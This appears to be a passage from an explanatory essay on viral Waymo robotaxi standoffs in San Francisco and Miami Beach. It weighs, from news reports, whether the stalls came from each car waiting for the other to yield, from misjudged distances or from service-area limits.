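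According to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, Waymo said that two of its cars had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn, that the cars were unoccupied, and that it was looking into the incident.

Although the video became famous as a standoff, the blockage began with a minor collision. The first two cars may have stayed put because they had touched, and the third because they were in its way. The collision may have happened because each car expected the other to wait, which would be an equilibrium mismatch, or because one misjudged a distance while turning in a tight space. Waymo's statement is consistent with either explanation.

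The second video, from Miami Beach, looks more like mutual caution. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes a 21-second clip, shared by ABC News in 2026, of two Waymo cars stopped at an intersection near Fifth Street and Alton Road. The person filming says that both are trying to turn and can't work it out, while traffic builds up behind one of them. Then one car turns right, and people cheer. The newspaper couldn't establish when this happened, and Waymo didn't immediately respond to its request for comment.

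A car can also get stuck when there is no other car to negotiate with. Miami New Times reports that one Waymo got stuck on a causeway in January 2026 and held up at least a dozen vehicles. Another trapped its passenger on a ramp for 45 minutes after reaching the edge of its service area. KTVU reports that several Waymo cars in San Francisco stopped traffic in both directions because one of them had trouble entering a garage.

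The public evidence therefore doesn't show which of these incidents, if any, were failures of equilibrium selection. To find out, investigators would need each car's record of what it had detected, which actions it had evaluated and what it had predicted the other car would do. The two cars in Miami Beach were in the same position as two cautious cars at the bridge if each predicted that the other would turn first, but not if one was waiting for a pedestrian outside the frame.
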